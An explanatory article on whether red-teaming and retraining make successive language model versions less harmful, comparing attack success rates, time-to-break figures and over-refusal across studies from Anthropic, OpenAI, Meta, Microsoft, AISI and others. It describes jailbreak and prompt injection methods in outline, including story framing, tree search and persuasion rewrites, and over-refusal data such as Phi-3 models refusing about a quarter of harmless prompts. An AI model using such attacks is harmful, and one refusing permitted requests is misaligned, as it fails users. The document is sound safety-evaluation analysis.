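# Does Red-Teaming Make Successive Versions of a Language Model Less Harmful?

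## How red-teaming results are turned into a comparison between versions

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a language model produce harmful outputs so that its developer can find and measure its faults. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, which generate replies to text. Companies often release several versions a year, and with a major release they usually publish a system card, a document that compares the new version's test results with those of older ones. Many of the safety figures in a system card come from red-teaming. A better score for the new version can suggest that attacking the old one and repairing its faults made the model less harmful, but whether that is right depends on how the results of individual attacks were turned into the published percentage.

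A probe is a single prompt or conversation that an attacker writes to draw out a harmful output. "Harmful" covers anything from insults to help with a weapon, and people disagree about many cases in between. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is a probe that gets around refusals, and a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads while doing a job for somebody else, such as an email or a web page.

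### Who does the attacking

Some red-teamers are specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of testing by four private firms, whose staff could see live labels from OpenAI's protective filters that a real attacker would never see. Several of these firms had worked on earlier launches and had built up their techniques over time. Their experience helps them find faults, but it also means a later version may face better attackers than its predecessor did, which makes the two results harder to compare.

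Crowdworkers provide a wide range of attacks, but not expertise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) analyses and releases 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 paid US crowdworkers. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks. Some attacks asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers did not know whether the workers knew enough to evaluate the answers.

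The newest red-teamers are language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learns to attack by playing against a population of other models. It receives a reward when an attack succeeds, the defending models receive one when they resist and still finish their task, and both sides improve together. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

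### One finding, from attack to retest

Suppose a tester finds that a model which normally refuses to write a threatening letter will write one as part of a short story. A judge then decides whether this attack produced a harmful letter. The judge may be the tester, a panel of people, or another model working from a written policy. If the letter is judged harmful, the developer pairs the conversation with a better answer, such as a refusal or a scene that keeps the letter vague, and trains the model further on this and many other examples. Somebody then sends the original attack to the retrained model and checks the reply. OpenAI describes the same routine for jailbreaks that people report after a release: "we reproduce, mitigate and retest".

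Wallace and colleagues argue that models trained on a small collection of attacks can quickly overfit to its patterns and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, so they use a program to generate attacks in bulk. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors in training every successive production model since GPT-5.2.

Retraining takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. In preference training, nobody has to write an ideal answer. Instead, people compare two replies and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices and uses it to score new replies. The developer then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well, a step called reinforcement learning.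 The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that don't come from human choices. For GPT-Red and its opponents, the reward comes largely from automatic checks on whether the attack worked and whether the defending model completed its task.

Instead of changing the model, a developer can add a safeguard around it, such as a filter that reads requests or blocks replies. A headline figure can hide which of the two was done. In testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found and measured how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark an attacker could complete with it. With blocking switched off, the figure was 83.0%, almost the same as for the model without any jailbreak (83.6%). With the safeguards running it fell to 10.0%, and after further mitigations to 0%. From outside,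 the jailbreak no longer works, but most of the protection came from the blocking, and these figures don't show that the model itself became less willing to help.

A comparison between versions has to specify whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI runs most of the safety tests in its system cards with them off. Organizations also define "safeguards" differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from many companies, counts refusal training as one.

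### The attack success rate

The usual summary of a round of attacks is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (attacks judged to have produced a harmful output ÷ all attacks made) × 100%

If two versions of a model are given the same ten probes, and version A gives a harmful output on four and version B on one, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 40% to 10%. So far, the only thing open to dispute is the judge's labeling of outputs as harmful or harmless.

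Models do not always give the same reply to the same prompt, so testers often try each probe more than once. Suppose they send each of the ten probes to version A three times, and nine of the thirty attempts succeed, spread over six probes. The ASR is 30% per attempt, but 60% per probe if a probe counts as successful when any of its three attempts works. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a per-attempt rate, dividing confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts. It counts a jailbreak as confirmed if at least four of five judges vote for it, and it counts each disguised version of a harmful request as a separate attempt. Wallace and colleagues, in an experiment on how attackers use repeated tries, report the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. Because the two rates measure different things, they can't be compared directly.

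The gap between the conventions widens with the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an attacker who tries fifteen times has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots some jailbreak results against the number of attacks allowed, *n*, and credits the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attacks.

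No version of the attack success rate (ASR) measures how useful a model is. A model that refused every request would score zero, the best possible score, so developers also track over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Four ways to compare two versions

The design that takes the least work is replay, in which the developer runs a fixed set of probes, unchanged, on each version to learn whether the new one still fails on known cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card has a table of this kind for four successive versions, built from conversations that represent difficult cases in real use. Because every version answers the same prompts, OpenAI can use a paired statistical test. It uses McNemar's test, which sets aside the prompts where both versions got the same verdict and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Between GPT-5.3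 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content and from 0.904 to 0.827 on hate, but OpenAI marks only the first, smaller fall as statistically significant. That can happen when a category has fewer prompts, or when the versions disagree in both directions. Replay also puts an old version at a disadvantage if the probes were collected because they beat it. OpenAI acknowledges this for one fixed set in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it calls the lower scores of earlier models "expected".

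In fresh red-teaming, attackers start again on each version, so the result shows how often they can break that model when they are free to adapt to it. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red the same scenarios and tools against each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards and let it look for new attacks each time. Its success rate fell with each model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The models were tested without production safeguards, and Wallace and colleagues say real attackers would therefore succeed less often. The hard part of this design is keeping the attacker constant, which is easier with a program that can be rerun unchanged than with human testers, who learn, tire and get replaced.

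A success rate is of little use for comparing versions when attackers eventually break all of them. AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined, so a yes-or-no count shows no improvement. They can instead measure how much time, money or skill an attacker needs before the first reliable success. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours on the other, where it required a new attack. The difference is roughly fortyfold, but AISI does not identify the two systems as versions of one model, so the figure cannot be used to measure progress within a model family.

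In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and put the cost above $14,000. Again, these are rival products, not successive versions. FAR.AI chose that comparison deliberately, arguing that developers usually measure a model only against its predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure.

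All three of those designs involve either someone trying to cause trouble or prompts that testers picked for being hard. A sample of ordinary use instead estimates how often harmful outputs will turn up in everyday conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent real conversations, removes the older model's last reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. An automatic judge then labels the new replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the rate in the sample serves directly as a forecast, which the developer can check against real traffic after release.

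OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. On its fixed set of difficult prompts about hate and harassment, the same model failed on 1.8%, about 200 times as often. Both figures are valid, but they cover different prompts, and the categories do not match exactly. The difficult prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly, while the sample used for the forecast consists mostly of ordinary requests and will include very few from determined attackers.

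### An early study of red-teaming at scale

The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work. They aimed to use the same data to find, measure and reduce harmful outputs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices and used it to build safer assistants, which the crowdworkers also attacked.

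The researchers tested models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights), and four types at each size:

- a plain language model, with a single sample conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- a prompted model, with fourteen sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful;
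- a model that had gone through RLHF with that preference model.

The researchers measured each attack's success in two ways: by the attacker's rating from 0 to 4, and by the preference model's score for the worst reply in the conversation. On the second measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack. The other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, although the largest RLHF model matched them on the preference model's score. The researchers thought the rejection sampling models often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompting had looked effective in their earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts. They suggested that those prompts were less adversarial than the ones a live attacker writes.

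The finding about RLHF and size calls for caution because the trend appears in the preference model's scores, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that RLHF had trained the models to do well on those scores. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The study did have a strength that many later comparisons lack. It assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking, so skilled attackers could not choose to concentrate on one model.

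The study compared kinds of model rather than successive releases. A 52-billion-parameter model is not a later version of a 2.7-billion-parameter one, and rejection sampling is closer to a safeguard than to retraining because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between the prompted model and the RLHF model, since attacks on the largest prompted model supplied the data for the preference model. That comparison covers only one round of red-teaming and retraining. Developers now repeat the process with every release, and people who study the results disagree about its cumulative effect.

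One view is that each round of attack and retraining leaves a model that produces fewer harmful outputs than the last. Another is that the gains are real but uneven, larger for some harms than for others and sometimes lost in a later version. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues for a third view, that most published comparisons cannot settle the question because the attack success rates they compare do not measure the same thing.

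## The case that red-teaming and retraining reduce harmful outputs

The companies that build language models mostly hold that red-teaming and retraining reduce harmful outputs. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI issued two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, says the company has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse "with each successive launch" since February 2026. The UK government takes a similar view of the industry as a whole. It wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of AISI's trends report, that "huge strides are being made", but noted that testers could still get past every system's protections.

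If attacks that look different exploit the same weakness, training on some of them will also block others that nobody has tried yet, and the next attacker will have to search for longer. Proponents of red-teaming and retraining expect successful attacks to become rarer, harder to find and less severe, but they need not believe that a model can become unbreakable. The most direct way to check is to measure how long attackers take to succeed before and after retraining.

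### A controlled test of the loop

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested red-teaming and retraining at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They chose a task on which non-experts could easily recognize a failure. A system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. One language model writes candidate sentences. A smaller model, called the classifier, scores each candidate for the likelihood of injury and rejects those above a threshold. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier, so they tested the method on a safeguard, not on the model that writes the text.

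The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but were scored as safe by the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors had a software tool that helped them choose which words to change. Each time the researchers added attacks to the training data, they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so that later classifiers could not improve merely by seeing more examples.

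Contractors then attacked the original classifier and the final one. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both conditions. The figures without the tool are less certain because they come from a smaller experiment. They show a 2.2-fold increase, but the data are consistent with anything from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold. The two classifiers from the intermediate rounds fell in between, and each was harder to beat than the one before.

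The design makes these numbers unusually trustworthy. In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier every working day without revealing which one. A skilled contractor was therefore as likely to face the original version as the final one, and contractors could not deliberately try less hard against the version that was supposed to be better.

Two further results support the case for retraining. First, the remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each snippet had got past, rated ten snippets per classifier for severity. The worst snippet for the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died in the past. Second, most attacks that got past the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining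 faults were there before retraining.

The gain was still modest. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system that would never fail, but a contractor with the tool could still make the final classifier fail about twice an hour. The last test also used the same kind of attack as the last round of training. When the researchers used the tool, they found more serious failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. Retraining made no visible difference on about 100,000 ordinary snippets. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, which left almost no room for improvement. Missing so few required strict thresholds, at which all four also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

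### Llama 2 and GPT-4

Meta used a similar measure on a chatbot. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, and define a quantity γ (gamma) for the success of the attackers:

γ = prompts found that trigger a violating response ÷ (people × hours)

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time a red-teamer needed to find a working prompt rose from 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. This fourfold change is larger than Redwood's, and it was measured in a model that writes its own replies.

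The fourfold fall in γ is also much harder to interpret. Touvron and colleagues give the two values without error bars and don't say who attacked which version. If the later rounds relied on less experienced people, or if Meta directed its testers to areas where the model was already strong, γ would have fallen without any change in the model. If the testers improved with practice, the real gain was larger than fourfold.

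Meta also tracked what it called a rejection rate, which averaged 90% from one candidate model to the next. To calculate it, Meta took the prompts that had triggered violating responses in earlier red-teaming exercises, ran them on the new candidate, and counted the share that no longer did so. If testers had found 200 such prompts, about 20 would still work on the next candidate. The older model would score zero by construction, and the rate doesn't count prompts that work only on the new candidate.

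If testers found new attacks as quickly as Meta fixed the old ones, the rejection rate would stay at 90% but γ would not change. For Llama 2 both figures improved, which is stronger evidence that red-teaming and retraining reduce harmful outputs than a high rejection rate alone.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4, also from 2023, contains less measurement. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack early versions of the model and used some of their findings in further training. The GPT-4 system card compares replies from an early version, trained to follow instructions, with replies from the launch version, which had received more safety training. Typically the early version gives harmful help and the launch version declines. OpenAI chose these pairs as illustrations, so they show that the behaviour changed on those prompts but not how often it changed. The best-known figure from that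 release is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Because GPT-3.5 is an earlier product, not the early version of GPT-4, the 82% reflects everything OpenAI changed between two generations of model and doesn't show how much the red-teaming contributed.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

A year later Microsoft published a fuller description of the loop. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) covers a family of small models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Microsoft calls its method a "break-fix" cycle and divides it into five stages:

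1. Staff assemble safety training data from public datasets and from new examples based on the red team's reports.
2. They train the model on these data, mixed with ordinary preference data. They use supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model.
3. They run safety and quality tests on many versions and pick the most promising as release candidates.
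4. A central red team, independent of the people who do the training, attacks the candidates.
5. Staff work out from the tests and the attacks where the model is still weak, and this determines the next batch of training data.

Microsoft went round this cycle several times and concluded that repetition dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning usually can.

The red team imitated two kinds of user, each in both single-message and longer exchanges. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content, while an "intermediate adversary" tries known jailbreaks or simple disguises for the request. Microsoft chose these roles because they match the most common ways users might draw out harmful content. That is a sensible priority for a small open model, but the results therefore have little bearing on expert attackers.

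To measure the overall effect, Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. The amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average. This is a relative reduction, so a drop from 40% harmful responses to 10% would count as 75%. Microsoft warns that the percentages of harmful responses "are inflated" because the red team wrote its prompts to cause harmful outputs. The reduction may also be inflated if the team kept prompts because they had worked once (a selection effect).

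Microsoft's other tests allow a rough check on the 75% figure, because they also include Phi-2, the previous model in the family. In one of them, GPT-4 plays a hostile user in a long conversation and then grades the replies. Phi-2 continued harmful text in 2.9% of cases, and the three Phi-3 models did so in 0.3% to 1.0%. In the jailbreak scenario, the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 15.0% to between 10.7% and 12.3%. Requests for third parties' protected material showed no improvement. Phi-2 failed on 24.0% of them, and the Phi-3 models failed on 24.0% to 25.3%. Phi-2 and Phi-3 differ in much besides safety training, so this comparison isolates its effect no better than the 75% figure does. But it suggests that 75% is near the upper end of what the cycle achieved, and that a user who is not working from the red team's list would see a smaller change for some kinds of harm.

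Microsoft also measured the downsides of the extra safety using XSTest, a public test of refusals with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

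Phi-3-small refused far more harmful and harmless prompts than Phi-2 did. It refused nearly all the prompts it should have refused, but also about one in four of those it should have answered. Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. The size of the trade-off varies between models, since Meta's Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only a fifth as many harmless ones. A fall in harmful outputs after retraining can therefore be real and still result partly from the model refusing more prompts of both kinds.

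### From minutes to hours

All these figures come from developers or from small models. AISI tests the leading commercial systems from outside, and supporters of this view cite its results most readily. In its comparison of two attacks, the expert time needed to find one rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well, so the two times are comparable. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

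AISI links the progress to companies adding better refusal training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Retraining on red-team findings is only one of these measures, but the result fits the idea that protection comes from sustained work on attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies attributes the fortyfold change to deliberate investment by the companies. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found very little sign that models become secure simply by getting smarter, as Davies recalls some people had expected. The models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

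The 10 minutes include finding and applying an attack that was already public, but not the time someone else had spent inventing it. Closing off known attacks is useful, because criminals can read about them too. But the ratio compares looking up an attack with discovering a new one, so it doesn't show that the second system had forty times fewer weaknesses.

The improvement is also entirely in how long an attack takes. With its universal jailbreaks, AISI could extract forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so an attacker who spends the seven hours can get almost everything the safeguards are meant to block.

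AISI's results from 2026 appear in OpenAI's system cards and concern cybersecurity instead of biology. For GPT-5.5, released in April, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. For GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that it expected more testing to find similar ones.

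Supporters can point out that these times are hours rather than minutes, in a second field of misuse, but there is no sign of another large jump. "Within hours" is too vague to compare with six hours, and AISI's testers had help against GPT-5.6 that no outsider would get. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had labelled each message. The safeguards could therefore have improved even if the number of hours stayed the same, but they could equally have stopped getting better.

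### Old attacks and new ones: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the most developed recent example of the practice. In *Safety overview* (2026), the company describes regression testing, in which it replays jailbreaks from previous testing periods to make sure they still fail, and a new round of automated red-teaming with its latest attack programs.

The two checks gave different results. OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. Attackers who reused previously reported cyber jailbreaks could not get Astra to produce a working exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. But when the attack programs searched for new methods, they found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which replay alone would have missed.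 OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks and continued testing.

Those tests covered Astra together with its safeguards. For the model on its own, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. As with other fixed sets, the new model may simply have learned the style of the attacks. OpenAI took some precautions against this in the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card. Half of the prompts in its fixed sets came from an attack program that had supplied no training data. A separate test used attackers that could adapt over several turns and had also played no part in training. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

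The September release supports the optimistic view more strongly than GPT-5.6 did in July. OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 about as robust as GPT-5.5 on the adaptive jailbreak test, and most of that release's gains came from filters and monitors. In September, both the model itself and the whole system improved, at least on OpenAI's tests.

Outside testers also found improvement. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks that would both defeat OpenAI's policies and leave the model capable enough to be dangerous, and none of them found one. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 prompt injection attacks from its own competitions to estimate that an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests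 it should refuse, up from 66.2%. The share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%. Microsoft had measured a similar but much larger effect in Phi-3.

OpenAI reports that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure is a partial count, and the company says its attack programs have become more efficient, so the lower number doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less thoroughly. A more useful comparison between versions would be the computing time that the same program needed before its first success against each model, which would be the machine equivalent of AISI's hours.

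### Why effort is better evidence than replay

Replaying old attacks against a new version shows whether particular repairs have held. Developers need to know this, but replay doesn't test what happens when an attacker whose favourite method has stopped working looks for another. Measuring how much effort a tester needs to break each version does. The tester can drop whatever fails and try something else, so a version that has merely memorized its predecessor's failures will be only slightly harder to break. The comparison also favours neither version at the start, because nobody chose the attacks for having beaten one of them.

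Measuring the effort needed to find a jailbreak also fits developers' goals. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

However, what an hour of work achieves depends on who does it. Davies himself calls time to break a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Redwood's contractors and researchers had the same tool and classifier but found failures of different severity. AISI's seven hours came from an expert, and a novice or a well-funded criminal group might take a different amount of time. FAR.AI's dollar estimates avoid part of this problem because they all come from the same toolkit.

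The subject of the attack matters just as much. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, so a single time for a model can be badly misleading. Someone who spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can also publish it, and everyone else can then copy it in a few minutes until the developer responds.

Attackers also learn between rounds. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If testers keep improving, the hours they need will understate how much the model has improved. The hours will overstate it if an experienced tester leaves, or if the safeguards change so much that old skills no longer apply. Redwood avoided the problem by having the same pool of people attack all the versions in random order, without knowing which was which.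 A company that tests each model as it comes out can't do this unless it keeps the old version and its safeguards running and has the testers attack it again.

Finally, AISI's fortyfold figure compares only two systems, with one search time for each, and search times vary a great deal by luck. If every minute of an expert's work has the same small chance of producing a working attack, and two systems are equally hard to break, the probability that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For a threefold difference this is 25%, so a difference of that size would mean very little. For a fortyfold difference it is 1/41, or about 2.4%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation of AISI's result, even before considering that the first tester had a public attack available. But AISI offered the pair as an example of progress in one of the most heavily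 defended areas, and two systems chosen for that purpose cannot establish how quickly systems in general are improving, or whether the next version of either one will be harder to break.

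## The case that gains are uneven and sometimes reversed

A system card usually compares a new model with its predecessor on the developer's own tests. Several outside researchers have tried one set of harmful requests on successive models from the same company, and found that some did better than their predecessors and others did worse. These researchers accept that retraining removes particular faults, but doubt that a higher version number is a good reason to expect fewer harmful outputs. This matters to a school or company that tested one version and is about to switch to the next.

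Reversals are unsurprising because a new version usually differs from the old one in more than its safety training. It may have new training data, accept new kinds of input or answer more questions, and any of these changes can bring back a fault that the developer had fixed.

### Eight models and one set of prompts

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts as pairs, one in text alone and one combining text with an image. The prompts asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, often through role play or a false justification. Each model received each prompt once, with no follow-up.

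Raters scored each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. They also marked default refusals, in which the model simply declined. Each reply received at least a dozen ratings on average, for a total of 82,256 (47,408 for the older models and 34,848 for the newer ones).

Ford and colleagues give the usual formula for the ASR, but their published counts fit a more specific rule, the share of individual ratings above 1. The table gives that share, calculated from the counts, and the share of ratings of 3 ("moderately harmful") or higher.

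| Older → newer model | Rated harmful at all | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

By the first measure, the two families that started out safest got worse, and the two weakest, from Mistral and Alibaba, got better. Claude still had the lowest rate in both generations, and Pixtral had the highest.

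The verdict on GPT is different under the second measure. Its entire increase came from "mildly harmful" ratings, which rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude got worse on both measures, although about 70% of its increase was also in the mild category. Ford and colleagues define mild harm as "minor, negligible impact", so a reader who cares mainly about serious harm could reasonably call GPT-5 an improvement.

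Simple percentages ignore the fact that some prompts are more dangerous than others and some raters are stricter. To allow for this, Ford and colleagues fitted an ordinal mixed model, a regression for ratings that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. In outline:

log odds of a rating above *k* = (model and prompt format) + (prompt) + (rater) − (threshold *k*)

Here *k* runs from 1 to 4, and each threshold separates two neighbouring ratings. The regression gives each prompt and each rater its own adjustment, and also controls for the raters' age group and gender.

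With images, GPT-5 scored 1.42 higher than GPT-4o on this scale, which makes the odds of a harsher rating about four times as high. On text alone it scored 0.72 lower, which roughly halves the odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.20 higher than its predecessor with images but only 0.23 higher on text, where the two confidence intervals overlap. Most of the deterioration in both families therefore came from prompts with images. Ford and colleagues warn that the fitting procedure had not fully converged, so the exact values are less reliable than their direction.

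### Conflicting figures and a new panel of raters

The paper contains a second set of rates for the older models that doesn't match the first. In the main results, GPT-4o has an ASR of 6.7% with images and 4.3% on text, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is below 3% on both. With GPT-5 at 26–27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19–20%, these rates would mean increases of about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, but Ford and colleagues report increases of 8 and 10 points.

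The table in their appendix gives 19% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matches increases of 8 and 10 points. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had already published the first round of results, with 19% for GPT-4o and about 11% for Claude. The very low figures look like an error, because they also contradict the surrounding text, which describes text prompts as the more effective kind against every older model. Combining them with the later rates would show a roughly fivefold deterioration in GPT that did not happen.

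The change of raters is a harder problem. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The appendix lists 29 participants in total, so apparently nobody rated both. Different raters can change the measured rate, because a stricter second panel would make every newer model look worse. Having fewer raters does not in itself change the rate, since it is calculated as a share of ratings.

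The regression gives an idea of how much this could matter. It estimates the variance between raters at 0.36, so the average strictness of two panels drawn at random would differ with a standard error of

√(0.36/17 + 0.36/12) ≈ 0.23

That accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty Ford and colleagues report for the newer models. Chance differences between panels could plausibly shift the results by about 0.44 in either direction. An upward shift of that size would raise Claude's original rate of 11% to about 16%, so it could explain a good part of the rise to 19% but probably not all of it. The increases of 1.42 and 1.20 on prompts with images are well outside this range.

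The calculation assumes that both panels came from the same pool and had the same instructions. If the second panel had learned to treat borderline replies as mildly harmful, the effect could be larger, and it would show up where most of the increase is. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2. But the second panel gave Pixtral and Qwen lower scores than the first panel had given their predecessors, which a general rise in strictness would not produce. Having the second panel rate a few hundred of the old replies would have shown whether it was stricter.

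All three researchers work for Appen, which sells data labelling and model testing to AI developers, and they conclude that developers need repeated testing of this kind. Appen's commercial interest in that conclusion doesn't make the counts wrong, and the published tables are detailed enough to reveal the problems described here.

### Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study described earlier for its per-attempt success rate, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored language model wrote the attacks, using a program from the security laboratory that Nicola Franco heads at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

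All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacking model tries several versions of a request, reads the replies and develops the most promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one of each kind per request. The last two rows of the table leave out attempts that got an empty reply.

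| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model had the highest overall rate, three times that of the version it replaced. The rate rose most for persuasion: an attacker would have needed about 237 attempts per success against Fable 5 but only about 13 against Fable 5.1. The effort an attacker needs is the measure that best supports the optimistic view, and here it fell sharply.

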